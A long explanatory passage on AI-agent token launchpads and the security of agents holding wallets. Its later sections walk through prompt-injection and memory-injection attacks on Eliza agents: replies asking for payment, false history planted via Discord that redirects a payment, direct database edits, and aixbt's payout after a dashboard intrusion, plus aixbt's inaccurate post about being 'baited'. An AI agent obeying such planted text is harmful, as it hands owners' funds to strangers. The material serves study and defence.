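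His profit of 24,600 VIRTUAL comes from the other buyers. They paid 41,000 VIRTUAL in total, and only 16,400 real VIRTUAL remains in the pool after his sale. The buyer who spent the last 1,000 VIRTUAL before the curve ended got about 2.7 million tokens, less than a fiftieth of what the first buyer got for the same amount. Ana can be the first buyer herself, because the launch form includes a purchase.

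### Graduation and the locked pool

A token graduates when it moves from the bonding curve to an ordinary trading pool. Coin Bureau gives the threshold as 42,000 VIRTUAL of liquidity. In a 2025 Code4rena test on a copy of the live Base network, the creator spent 45,000 VIRTUAL at launch, and the token graduated after a further purchase of half a VIRTUAL. This is consistent with a 42,000 threshold but doesn't prove it. In another test, with different settings, about 35,100 VIRTUAL was enough for the token to graduate.

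Coinlive, a crypto news site, describes the threshold for one type of launch as 42,000 VIRTUAL of cumulative trading volume, while Coin Bureau describes it in terms of liquidity. Two people could trade the same 1,000 VIRTUAL back and forth until the volume reached 42,000, without liquidity reaching that level. Coin Bureau's description fits the contract better, since Code4rena also describes the threshold in terms of liquidity.

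Virtuals has called an agent a "prototype" before graduation and "sentient" afterwards. These names describe how the token trades, not what the software can do. In the code that Code4rena reviewed, the full setup creates a new token, a trading pool, a voting token, a DAO, a certificate of registration and a wallet, but no language model.

The new pool is on Uniswap, a set of contracts for exchanging tokens. It uses the same kind of formula, but without the notional reserve. If the pool opens with 42,000 real VIRTUAL and the 125 million unsold tokens, a million tokens cost 336 VIRTUAL, an eighth less than at the end of the curve.

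People who put money into a pool receive shares that they can later exchange for part of its contents. On the standard route, a contract locks these shares for ten years. This stops Ana from withdrawing the pool's VIRTUAL and disappearing, a fraud known as a rug pull. The lock doesn't stop anyone from selling tokens, though Forkast's *Virtuals Protocol* says it ensures long-term stability for holders. If the first buyer sells his 142.9 million tokens after graduation, he takes 22,400 of the pool's 42,000 VIRTUAL while every share stays locked.

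Graduation is not reliable proof of public interest either. Code4rena's researchers showed how a founder could force it with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. In their test, a trader spent 35,000 borrowed VIRTUAL on a new token, which made it graduate, and then sold his tokens into the new pool. He ended up 2,790 VIRTUAL short of what he owed. For that price, a founder could have a graduated token that nobody else had bought, with less than a tenth of the original VIRTUAL left in its pool. The researchers recommended a delay before holders can exchange their old tokens for the new ones. Coin Bureau warns that Code4rena's report does not establish which of the faults it describes remain in the current contracts.

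### Why the launch rules kept changing

Virtuals adopted the bonding curve because its first token sales, called initial AI offerings, worked badly. According to Four Pillars, bots bought tokens the moment they appeared and later sold them to slower buyers. The pools were also so small that an ordinary purchase moved the price sharply. The curve gave each token a market from the start. In the first three weeks, people created 1,000 agents. Baba, an analyst at the research firm Messari, compared the new platform to Pump.fun.

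The curve still rewarded buying first, as the example of the first buyer shows. Code4rena's researchers also found that a buyer could not set a minimum number of tokens to receive, so if a bot bought just before her, her purchase still went through at a worse price.

Genesis, introduced in spring 2025, allocated tokens by participation instead of speed or wealth. DWF Labs, a crypto investment firm, explains that users earned "Virgen Points" for activity on the platform and used them with VIRTUAL to join a launch. Bankless reported that 37.5% of a token's supply went to people who pledged points. Genesis also let developers publish when their own tokens would unlock. According to The Defiant's *AI Agent Token VIRTUAL Surges 32% on Genesis Launch Updates*, Virtuals presented this as a step towards fewer rug pulls.

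Bots could no longer win on speed alone, but people now competed for points. Bankless described a frenzy after early Genesis tokens rose to many times their launch price. One of them, BasisOS, rose 17-fold in a week. The total number of agents created had not changed since mid-January. Virtuals Protocol's *A quick overview of Virtuals' three proxy publishing mechanisms* (2026) later described access to Genesis as fair, but said good builders had no built-in way to raise money for long-term work.

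Unicorn, which followed later in 2025, dealt with this through Automated Capital Formation, which automatically sells the team's tokens while the whole supply is valued between $2 million and $160 million. A founder whose token never reaches a $2 million valuation gets nothing from these sales. Coin Bureau reports that the scheme sets aside 25% of the supply for fundraising and another 25% for the team.

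Unicorn also discouraged bots with a tax on early trades. In the version Coin Bureau describes for October 2026, the tax starts at 99% and falls to 1% over 60 seconds, 10 minutes or 98 minutes, unless the creator turns it off. The proceeds go towards buying back the agent's tokens. If the contract takes the tax before the purchase, the first buyer's 1,000 VIRTUAL is reduced to 10, which buys about 1.7 million tokens instead of 142.9 million. The tax applies to people as well as bots, so anyone who buys in the first seconds without knowing about it loses almost all of what they spent.

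In January 2026 Virtuals began offering three launch formats for different kinds of projects instead of seeking one that suited everybody. Pegasus, for new projects, reserved no tokens for the team, so founders had to buy theirs on the bonding curve. The existing Unicorn format continued. Titan, for established teams, had no bonding curve and required a valuation of at least $50 million and at least 500,000 USDC in liquidity.

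That amount of liquidity is small compared with the valuation. For example, a Titan pool might hold $500,000 of VIRTUAL and $500,000 of the agent's token, with the latter making up 1% of the token's supply. A holder who sold another 1% of the supply would receive about $250,000, and the price would fall by three-quarters unless others bought.

### The routes open in late 2026

By mid-2026 Virtuals had reorganized these formats into four modules. LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders* lists them as Fair Launch, Automated Capital Formation, 60 Days and Titan. Fair Launch is much like Pegasus in that it reserves no tokens in advance.

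60 Days addresses abandoned projects. The founder builds in public for 60 days and then chooses whether to continue. She can draw a stipend of up to $5,000 in each 30-day period. If she chooses to stop, eligible holders receive refunds from the money raised, the trading fees and the pool. Coin Bureau cautions that the refund may be less than the buyer paid. The refund also depends on the founder declaring that she is stopping. If she commits on day 60 and loses interest on day 70, it no longer applies.

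Occupy is a separate launch route in which buyers pay for the agent's token with tokenized shares, which are tokens meant to follow the price of a company's stock. According to Coin Bureau, Occupy charges no launch fee and opens the trading pool in the same transaction that creates the token. The creator chooses a permanent trading fee of 1%, 2% or 3%. The token's dollar price depends partly on the price of the company's shares. If those shares fall by 20% and nobody trades the agent's token, its dollar price also falls by 20%, regardless of what the agent does.

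### auto.fun, the launchpad from Eliza Labs

Eliza Labs opened its launchpad, auto.fun, on Solana on 17 April 2025. Jaupi's *Eliza Labs Launches ‘No-Code’ Platform for Creating AI Agents* describes it as a place to build and earn money from agents without programming. Solana Compass' *Auto.fun* stresses that an agent runs from launch, rather than only after its token reaches a milestone. The early Virtuals launchpad did require such a milestone.

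ElizaOS's *Auto.fun Launch and Updates* (2025) gives a notional reserve of 28 SOL and graduation at 113 SOL, with a flat fee of 6 SOL. On a constant-product curve, the price would rise about 16-fold by graduation if the 113 SOL includes the notional reserve, and about 25-fold if it does not. Either way, the first buyer has a smaller advantage over the last buyer than on the Virtuals curve.

auto.fun dealt with bots by letting the project buy first. According to BlockchainGamer.biz's *Launch your own AI agent via Eliza Labs’ auto.fun*, a team could acquire up to 50% of its token before the market opened, under a scheme called "Fairer Than Fair". On this type of curve, half the supply costs exactly the notional reserve, here 28 SOL, and the purchase quadruples the price. The scheme keeps the cheapest tokens from outside bots by giving them to the team, which can sell them to later buyers just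 as a bot would.

The platform used its 10% share of fees from graduated pools to buy ai16z tokens and add to their liquidity. ElizaOS described this as a compounding loop that would pass value to long-term ai16z holders. Walters declared the token's successor dead in 2026.

### Where the trading fees go

On the standard Virtuals route, each trade carries a 1% fee. The creator normally gets 70% of it and the Virtuals treasury gets 30%. If somebody buys $1,000 of FINCH, Ana gets $7 and the treasury gets $3. They get the same from a $1,000 sale, so Ana earns fees even when many holders are selling.

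The DefiLlama totals cited by Coin Bureau fit this split, since the treasury kept 30% of the fees for the month to 7 October 2026. Most of those fees must have come from sources other than new tokens, such as tokens that had already graduated. Trading on the bonding curves came to $256,616 in the last week of that period, which at 1% yields about $2,570 in fees, or $1,800 for all the creators together.

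Occupy splits its fee differently, with 30% going to the creator, 30% to Virtuals and 40% to a fund for the particular tokenized share. The creator's portion stays in the pool as permanent liquidity unless the creator chooses at launch to take it as income. According to Forkast, a ten-seat "AI Senate" elected by token holders governs each fund. Coin Bureau confirms the 40% but does not describe the elections.

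Creators may also receive less than the stated percentages. The 2025 contracts collected some fees in one token and exchanged them for another. Code4rena's researchers found that these exchanges had no effective minimum price, so a badly timed exchange could lose part of those fees.

### What holders own and what they can vote on

In late 2024, promoters described agent tokens as a form of shared ownership. Baba wrote that holders would get governance rights and economic rewards, and Four Pillars wrote that an agent's revenue would go to its co-owners. Under the 2025 contracts, voting in an agent's DAO required staking, or locking up, shares in the token's trading pool, so merely holding a graduated token gave no vote.

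In the forced-graduation test, the founder had bought about 3% of the tokens and the trader 89%. Yet the founder got every vote and the trader got none, because the contract staked the whole pool in the founder's name when the token graduated. A holder could get votes later by adding both VIRTUAL and agent tokens to the pool and staking the shares. The contract also allowed "private" agents, for which nobody could stake after the first person.

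The votes covered contributions to the agent, such as a new model or dataset. The contract recorded accepted contributions on the blockchain, but somebody (Ana, in Finch's case) still had to install them.

Even these votes were insecure in the reviewed code. Anyone could stake a tiny amount on behalf of a large holder and, in the same step, take control of that holder's votes. By repeating this, an attacker could collect a majority and pass his own proposal. Virtuals marked the finding "informative".

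Some tokens have a practical use. Coin Bureau reports that ETHY, the token of Ethy AI, supports credits for the agent's services. Participating projects can give up to 5% of their tokens to people who have locked up VIRTUAL. This benefits investors in the platform rather than existing holders of the agent's token.

Pump.fun lets creators link a token more directly to its agent's income by assigning part of the revenue to automatic purchases of the token, which may support its price. According to The Defiant's *Pumpfun Launches Automated Buyback Tool for AI Agent Tokens*, the creator can change the percentage at any time and claim whatever is left. Buyers therefore have no assurance that the current percentage will last.

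### How many tokens survive

LeoDex reports that more than 44,000 projects launched on Virtuals between October 2024 and mid-2026. Neither LeoDex nor Coin Bureau gives the number that graduated or the share that kept their value, so the total is little help in estimating a buyer's chances.

The nearest comparison is Raydium's LaunchLab, a Solana launchpad for tokens of all kinds. Dune, a blockchain data company, counted about 2,800 launches and just over 60 graduations there in the first few days of April 2025, a rate of roughly 2%. Some of the other tokens may have graduated later, and agent tokens on Virtuals may do better or worse. As an illustration rather than an estimate, 44,000 launches at the same rate would produce fewer than 1,000 graduates.

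Anyone can count how many Virtuals tokens have graduated, because the contract records a public "Graduated" event on the blockchain each time a token leaves the curve. The count should leave out tokens whose buyers used flash loans. To find out whether a token kept its value, an analyst could compare its price at graduation with what a holder could get by selling a fixed number of tokens 30 days, 90 days and a year later. The last quoted price isn't reliable, because it can stay unchanged for months when nobody trades.

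Lists of successful agents cannot replace such a count. Bankless highlighted BasisOS in spring 2025 because its price had risen 17-fold, but a list of failures from the same period would have given the opposite impression. A token can also continue to exist after its agent stops running.

### Whether agents need tokens

The best argument for tokens is that a programmer with no company and no investors can raise money in an afternoon. If Finch costs Ana $300 a month to run, her 0.7% of each trade covers this once people trade about $43,000 of FINCH a month, even if Finch has no paying customers. Automated Capital Formation could bring in much more. Buyers who believe in Finch also have a reason to promote and test it.

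Virtuals also says that a launch tests demand, and presents Pegasus as a way to find out whether the market needs an agent at all. Forkast similarly calls the token market a decentralized quality filter, because useful agents should attract users and their tokens should rise in price. Ethy AI, which has a token, had earned about $572,800 from jobs by October 2026, by the platform's own count. This is some evidence that tokens and working products can go together, but it does not show that the token helped Ethy AI find customers.

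The filter works only if buyers can tell good software from good publicity, and little in the launch process helps them do so. A creator can launch a token without a working agent, and her fees depend on how much people trade it. If Ana spends a month making Finch's reports more accurate and nobody notices, she earns nothing extra from FINCH, while a joke that spreads on X could bring in enough fees to cover her costs for a year. Virtuals also rewards attention directly through a scheme called Hyperboost, which, according to Coin Bureau, pays people for trading and producing content in the 14 days after a token graduates.

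Payment conditions based on market value don't reliably measure an agent's usefulness. Unicorn makes founders wait for payment until a token is worth $2 million, and Virtuals treats this value as proof of performance. A high price shows that people want the token, but they may want it because they expect to resell it for more. A condition based on repeat customers would measure usefulness better. However, founders could fake customers too, and new projects would wait longer for their money.

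Agents can also earn USDC through ACP without having a token. Tiger Research argues that Virtuals' core work is providing such infrastructure rather than issuing tokens, but Coin Bureau considers demand for agents' services less established than the business of launching tokens.

The evidence so far supports using tokens to raise money, but not to identify useful agents. A fair test would follow similar agents with and without tokens for a year, then compare how many still worked and how many customers came back. Until somebody does that, a rising token price is a reason to examine what an agent does, but not enough to conclude that the agent is useful.

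## Testing whether strangers can make an Eliza agent pay them

A stranger can take Finch's money without its private key if he can influence the text its model reads. In prompt injection, he writes text that the model mistakes for an instruction to follow. He can send it to the agent himself (direct prompt injection) or put it on a web page or other source the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). In memory injection, he adds false history to the agent's stored memory, which misleads the agent later.

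Prompt injection alters the user prompts (*p* in Patlan and colleagues' notation) or the outside data (*d*) in an agent's context, and memory injection alters the stored history (*h*). The model receives all three as one text. Labels in the text may name each message's author, but the model cannot check them.

Finch is open to both attacks because it reads replies from anyone on X, saves them and can make payments. If it read only Ana's messages, a stranger could not easily manipulate it. If it had no wallet, a manipulated reply might embarrass Ana but would not cost her any cryptocurrency.

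Prompt injection usually takes effect at once, but memory injection may have no visible effect until days later, when somebody else makes an ordinary request. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) describes an earlier case in which a researcher planted false memories in ChatGPT and later got its Mac app to send a copy of the user's conversations to his own server. That memory served a single user, whereas an Eliza agent can have one memory for everybody who writes to it, so a stranger's message can affect another person's payment.

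### A payment to anyone who asked

In 2025 Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation connected an Eliza agent to an X account and a wallet on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. The agent's job was to post and answer replies. When a reply asked it to send 0.001 ETH to an address, it did. They repeated the test on the main Ethereum network, and the agent paid again, with real money.

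The reply was a plain request for payment, and no code checked whether the person asking was entitled to it. The prompt probably contributed too. Patlan and colleagues print a version with their own defences added, and it still requires the model to include an action if a post asks for something similar to an available one. If transfers are among the available actions, a model that pays a stranger is following its instructions.

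The defences were tags around all outside text, an instruction to treat anything inside them as data, and warnings about harmful instructions and transfers of funds. These stopped the simple attack, but no prompt-based defence on X blocked the stranger's request if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. The history the model read included a record of that payment, but nothing that an attacker had planted. Patlan and colleagues suggest that the model accepted the new request because it resembled something the agent had already done.

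A later version of the study, for the Financial Cryptography 2026 conference, says that Eliza blocks many simple prompt injections by default. The study gives no success rate for Eliza itself, and its case study does not name the model behind the agent. The two payments therefore show that an Eliza agent could pay a stranger who asked, but not how often such requests would succeed.

### False history from Discord

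In the next test, a researcher playing the attacker sent the agent a Discord message containing false history and a harmless question. The agent answered the question, and the software stored the whole message. About a minute later, someone on X asked the same agent to send 0.001 ETH on the test network to a particular address. The runtime added the stored text to the prompt, the model gave the attacker's address as the recipient instead, and the code signed the payment.

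The agent's public reply showed the substitute address, so an attentive user could have noticed the change. But the agent announced the completed payment less than half a minute later, without waiting for anyone to object.

The manual for release 0.25.9 describes a separate memory for each platform, which should have prevented this. But in the installation that Patlan and colleagues tested, one database held the history of all users and platforms, and plugins regularly received parts of it. Ana can check her version by telling Finch a harmless made-up fact on Discord and then asking about it on X.

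They also tried direct memory injection, in which the attacker writes to the agent's database himself. They tested it on an agent that handles transfers on Cosmos, a family of blockchains. After they added a false entry to its database, the agent sent a test-network payment to the attacker instead of the recipient the user had named. This attack is harder because it requires access to the database, but many Eliza operators keep their agents' memory with online storage services. A false entry can also be hard to find, because Ana would have to search thousands of old messages for it, while she could compare a character file with her own copy in seconds.

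According to Patlan and colleagues, Virtuals' GAME has a similar shared memory when people use it for DAOs, but they did not test GAME.

Eliza agents managed roughly $25 million in assets in early 2025, according to the project's website, and that was the most thieves could have taken from them. Patlan and colleagues also cite a peak market value of $2.59 billion, but that is the value of the token.

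### CrAIBench

To measure how often such attacks succeed, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks based on the AgentDojo test suite. In a typical task, the agent checks the price of ETH and places an order that fits the recent trend. The attacker may want to change the details of an action or trigger a different one. Code then checks what changed in the simulated accounts, so no one has to judge the agent's answer.

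| Area | Multi-step tasks | Attacks on them | Single-step tasks | Attacks on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers, staking and other basic operations | 25 | 50 | 7 | 14 |
| Trading | 78 | 390 | 16 | 80 |
| DAO votes and NFTs (unique tokens, often linked to pictures) | 32 | 124 | 8 | 27 |
| Total | 135 | 564 | 31 | 121 |

The multi-step tasks ran on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each attack used the same core text once as a prompt injection and once as a false memory. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, prompt injection almost never succeeded, while memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time. Memory injection did better even though the false memories had only a neutral introduction, while the prompt injections had a persuasive frame written on the assumption that the attacker knew the user's name and the agent's model.

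One set of instructions told the model to ask the user before any financial transaction. This worked well against prompt injection but much less well against memory injection, especially in the DAO and NFT tasks, which had the most manipulative attacks. d'Oleire Uquillas explains in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, on the Princeton AI lab's blog, that the agent would ask for permission but still fill in the attacker's address. A user who agrees without reading the address therefore approves a transfer to the attacker.

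Patlan and colleagues also tested three programs that scan text for prompt injection, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The best of them, Meta's PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the malicious memories. Another, DataSentinel, stopped almost none of the attacks and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. According to the researchers, the programs miss false memories because they look for commands, and a false memory resembles a conversation that has already ended.

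Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, worked much better. They took Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 14 billion parameters, and trained it on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. They then tested it on the single-step tasks:

| Version of the model | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack |
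|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| Original with defensive instructions | 55.4% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

The defensive instructions reduced thefts but more than halved the share of users' tasks that the model completed under attack. Fine-tuning the model reduced thefts without this drop.

The meaning of the middle column is unclear. Patlan and colleagues say it counts only tasks completed without harmful side effects, but the original model's 85.1% and 44.6% add up to almost 130%, so in at least 36 of the 121 attacks the model must have done what both the user and the attacker wanted.

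### From benchmark scores to real thefts

CrAIBench puts the false memory straight into the prompt. A real attacker first has to get it stored, and the software then has to retrieve it at the right moment:

P(theft) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, once stored) × P(followed, once retrieved)

The 55.1% is an estimate of only the last factor. If an agent stores half of an attacker's messages in usable form and retrieves one in five of those when somebody requests a payment, the chance of a theft per message is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.551, or about 5.5%. If the agent stores everything and always loads recent history, the chance stays close to 55%.

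All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026. The more capable ones resisted both attacks better, so a current model may do better still. But four models from two companies are a weak basis for a forecast, and resistance to memory injection improved much less than resistance to prompt injection. A more realistic test would require attacking running agents that store and retrieve their own memories. Shapira and colleagues used a similar set-up in *Agents of Chaos*, where the agents had persistent memory, email accounts and access to Discord. Adding a wallet on a test network would let researchers count unauthorised payments as well.

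The fine-tuning result is tentative because the tests were small and simple. The 1.7% is 2 of 121 attacks, and the improvement on tasks without an attack, from 83.9% to 87.1%, is one more task out of 31. Patlan and colleagues tested the model only on one-step tasks and trained it on the same kind of attack they tested it against. An attacker who knew about the training could try a different kind.

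He can also try more than once, since replying to an agent on X costs him little. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2/121, at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a close copy of a failed attack will probably fail too. Still, a failure rate that would be excellent for a chatbot can be too high for a program that makes irreversible payments.

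These figures don't measure how often thieves use such attacks. Some thefts from agents don't involve manipulating the model, and the operator of aixbt, a well-known agent that lost money, denied that its model had been manipulated.

### Walters' reply and later changes

Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* (2025) reports an exchange between Walters and Patlan through the technology site Ars Technica. Walters said that an agent's administrator can require validation and authentication before a payment. Patlan replied that memory injection defeats defences based on a person's role. The false history changes the recipient of a payment ordered by the real administrator, so checking who ordered the payment doesn't reveal the attack.

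Patlan is right about role checks, but Walters also mentioned validation. Code could compare the recipient's address in the transaction with the address in the latest request and refuse to sign if they differ. That would have stopped the redirected payment on X, where the user had given a full address. It would not help if the user had written "pay the designer" and left the agent to find the address in its memory. The weakness in Walters' answer is that Eliza's payment plugins did not include such controls by default, so operators have to add them.

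Later versions of Eliza offer some of these controls. elizaOS's *Trust (runtime)* describes trust scores for people and other agents, and actions that require a minimum score. The trust scores in the early Solana plugin rated tokens instead. The operator has to turn the newer feature on, and the document's example is a rule for shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system), not payments. If Ana applied such a rule to Finch's transfer action, it would block a stranger's simple request, but it would not stop a false memory from changing the recipient of her own payment. The scores can also change with a person's history of interactions, so a patient attacker might build up a high score.

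elizaOS's *Security architecture* lists ten groups of protections, mostly against conventional hacking. For instance, the database interface accepts only queries that read data, which closes one route to direct memory injection. None of the ten addresses false history in an ordinary chat message, which the runtime itself saves.

Neither document mentions the Princeton study, so they are not evidence of a response to it. They also don't describe any check on where a stored memory came from, which is the main change Patlan and colleagues recommend for the memory system. The signing policy described earlier comes closer to preventing losses from the payments it covers, because it applies whatever led the model to order a payment.

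### Defences in the model and limits in code

A defence in the model makes harmful actions less likely, while a limit in code blocks certain actions whatever the model outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, makes a similar distinction in an issue brief, saying that model developers still have work to do on prompt injection and memory poisoning, while those who deploy agents can already use fixed controls, such as giving each agent only the access it needs. In *Security & Privacy*, OpenAI likewise tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers and to have users confirm destructive actions.

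The table compares the main defences against three kinds of failure. In the third failure, many fake accounts praise a worthless token until the agent buys it. Patlan and colleagues say this is a particular risk for agents that trade on social-media sentiment.

| Defence | A stranger requests a payment | False history changes the recipient | Fake posts lead to a bad purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text as untrusted | Stopped the simple test | Often fails | Little help, since the posts need not contain instructions |
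| Fine-tuning against false history | Not tested | 2 of 121 attacks succeeded, on simple tasks | Not tested |
| Code checks who is asking | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Code allows only listed recipients | Stops it, unless he is on the list | Stops it, unless the attacker is on the list | Does not stop it if the exchange is on the list |
| A person approves each payment outside the chat | Stops it if she reads the request | Stops it if she checks the address | Stops it only if she recognises the bad purchase |
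| Code caps spending | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |

The entries for code assume that the model cannot change the rules, that every payment passes through them, and that they check the final recipient. Eliza's signing policy does not check the final recipient for tokens such as USDC. The address in the approval request also has to come from the transaction itself. If the model writes the request, false history could make the model show Ana one address while the code pays another.

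Patlan and colleagues discuss two defenses they did not test: lists of approved recipients and manual confirmation by email or phone. They consider lists impractical for people who often pay new addresses, and manual confirmation a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. They would rather train models to understand financial responsibility as an auditor does. d’Oleire Uquillas draws a different conclusion from the same study and calls hard-coded rules, such as requiring a person's approval before any payment, the best protection currently available.

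For an agent with a wallet, the evidence favours d'Oleire Uquillas. The best result for a defence built into the model comes from 121 attacks on simple tasks, while a correctly enforced list of allowed addresses blocks payments to any other address, however persuasive the attack is. Training is still useful because code cannot check whether a permitted purchase is sensible, and a model that resists manipulation sends Ana fewer bad requests to reject.

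How much convenience she gives up depends on Finch's job. If it pays the same three suppliers every month, a list of three addresses is almost no inconvenience. But if it sends small rewards to new followers, as Luna did, a list would block the people it is meant to pay, and approving each reward would take hours. She would then have to accept that some strangers may trick Finch into paying them, and keep in its wallet only what she can afford to lose.

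## aixbt: checking what a well-known agent did by itself

aixbt is an account on X that comments on cryptocurrency markets and answers people who write to it. A developer known only as rxbt launched it through Virtuals in November 2024, with a token called AIXBT. By mid-January 2025 it had more than 300,000 followers, and small tokens often jumped in price after it mentioned them. Promoters and reporters usually call it autonomous. The evidence for that is good for its replies, weak for its own posts and mixed for its payments.

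The token gave access to the aixbt terminal, a website with the market data behind the posts. Khemani (2025) reported in *Analyzing the performance, technical characteristics, and potential value accumulation path* that access required 600,000 AIXBT, then worth over $200,000, and found no other use for the token.

### The software and its sources

Datawallet's *What is aiXBT?* reports that rxbt built the agent with GAME, Virtuals' planning framework. AIXBT's own *Overview* mentions "internal scoring mechanisms" but no framework. The token's launch on Virtuals doesn't show that the agent uses GAME, since the platform accepts any framework. Datawallet may be right, but its claim needs confirmation from rxbt or from the code.

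The general design is clearer. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate* quotes a blockchain engineer, Cygaar, who describes a program that collects posts from crypto accounts on X, combines them with blockchain data and picks out findings about projects. A language model then turns the findings into readable posts. This fits the project's overview, in which the agent draws on trends from the terminal. If Cygaar is right, ordinary code plays a large part in choosing subjects, and the model mostly writes the posts.

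The project lists its sources as social media, market indicators, news, blockchain records and private datasets. Datawallet says these include more than 400 influential X accounts. Somebody had to choose those accounts, and Khemani considers that choice the easiest place to manipulate aixbt. A developer paid to promote a token could add ten accounts that praise it. The code would then find the praise and the model would write the post, without a person writing or editing the text.

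Khemani cites MIRA, a token whose market value went from nothing to $70 million within hours in December 2024. aixbt posted about it but misunderstood what the project did. He thinks an autonomous bot could easily make such a mistake with only a few hours of information, but adds that the developers had chosen aixbt's sources.

### Replies and hourly posts

Khemani followed aixbt for nearly a month. It published a post at about ten minutes past each hour and answered more than 2,000 people a day. He estimated a 99% chance that the replies were completely autonomous, with nobody writing or approving them first.

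Khemani's evidence that a language model wrote the replies is stronger than his evidence that no person approved them. Two thousand replies a day is one every 43 seconds, too many for one person to write. But at half a minute each, reading them would take about 17 hours, which a few people working shifts could manage. When Khemani asked aixbt about football, it answered that Manchester City was competing with Liverpool for the league title, which had been true a year earlier. This looks like the mistake of a language model with old training data, but a person who knew nothing about football could still have approved the answer.

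The public reply log is better evidence because it showed each reply being created, evaluated and posted in real time. If only seconds passed between creation and posting, day and night, nobody had time to read the replies before they went out. Khemani reports no timings, but anyone could have measured them by saving the log for a few days.

The hourly posts had no log, and Khemani thought that people might have written and scheduled them. One person could write 24 short posts in an hour or two. The AIXBT project claims in its *FAQ* that posts are generated "without human interference or sponsorships". Outsiders can't check this, and even if it is true, a person could still choose the sources or hold back a post without interfering in how the model generates the text.

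Khemani suggested running aixbt in a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware described earlier for wallets. Outsiders could then verify which program produced a post, given suitable proofs from the hardware. They would still need the list of sources to judge whether the program had received a fair selection.

### Simulacrum, where a post is an order to pay

aixbt could also make payments, through a service called Simulacrum. A software company, Empyreal, launched it in late November 2024 so that people could make cryptocurrency payments by posting on X. According to FSInsight (2024), which wrote about it for investors, every X profile could serve as a wallet, and its owner didn't need to handle a private key.

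The Simulacrum's *Existential Attestation* describes a program that watches for public posts written as commands. The program asks a group of validators to confirm which account posted, when, and what the post contained. Once enough of them agree, the service carries out the command on a blockchain. FSInsight reports that at first there were three validators, all AI programs, and two had to agree.

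The validators confirm that an account published a post. They cannot tell whether a language model, the operator or a thief wrote it, and none of the published steps requires the owner's approval. Anyone who can post as Finch can therefore spend its money through Simulacrum. With an ordinary wallet, a thief who got into Finch's X account could post nonsense but could not sign a payment, because the key is kept elsewhere.

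Simulacrum's *FAQ* presents the limited set of commands as an advantage for AI agents, since a model only has to write a sentence in the right format. aixbt had done this within weeks of the launch. FSInsight reports that Simulacrum's own agent, Simmi, tipped aixbt $1,000. X users then prompted aixbt about creating a token through the service, which led to CHAOS, a token that reached a market value of over $35 million before falling to about $6 million. Strangers had therefore set off a blockchain transaction by writing to aixbt, though it is unknown whether rxbt approved it first.

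In December 2024, three months before the theft, FSInsight was enthusiastic about Empyreal's token but warned that anyone who gained access to a social media profile could also reach its funds.

### The theft of 18 March 2025

At about 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March, someone got into the dashboard that the aixbt team used to run the agent and queued two replies. Simulacrum treated one reply as a command and sent 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,000, to an X user called 0xhungusman. *aixbt agent reportedly tricked into sending 55.50 ETH to now-deleted-account* (Collymore, 2025) cites a blockchain record of one transfer for the whole amount. Invezz (2025) reports two transactions, perhaps because there were two replies. It is unclear what the other reply did.

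aixbt then posted that it had been "baited" into sending the money. rxbt contradicted this and blamed unauthorised access to the team's systems. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the team paused the dashboard, changed servers and replaced its keys. X suspended 0xhungusman's account. AIXBT was down more than 21% on the day when The Block checked its price.

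There are three possible explanations of how the order came to appear on X:

| Explanation | What the model did | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger tricked aixbt by writing to it on X | Wrote the order after a prompt injection | A model that resisted the trick, or a limit on payments |
| An intruder put finished replies in the queue | Nothing | Better protection of the dashboard, or a limit on payments |
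| An intruder entered prompts in the dashboard | Wrote the order on what looked like the operator's instructions | Better protection of the dashboard, or a limit on payments |

rxbt's account matches the second explanation. He or she spoke of "2 malicious replies" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent.

Several reports attribute the theft to malicious prompts instead, but they add little independent evidence. The Block's summary gives this explanation, while its article quotes rxbt's denial. The Block also describes the emptied account as a "simulation wallet" for model portfolios. aixbt had written "simu wallet", which almost certainly meant the Simulacrum wallet, since Simulacrum made the transfer. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* includes both the claim about malicious prompts and the phrase "simulation wallet", so it probably relies on The Block or a copy of its story. The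 OECD labels its summary as AI-generated.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* describes two fraudulent prompts that instructed the agent to transfer the money. The entry is based on a single news report, also hosted by the database, which says the breach affected the system's administrative controls and not the AI's decisions. Invezz writes that the hacker manipulated the AI into approving the payments, but also that rxbt denied the AI had been compromised.

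aixbt's post about being baited is poor evidence too. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* notes that the account also gave the loss as 30 ETH, which was wrong, and later switched to promising better security after a server migration. A language model doesn't know how somebody got into its operator's dashboard. It can only write about the theft from whatever text reaches it, and an agent that had just paid a stranger would plausibly write that it had been tricked.

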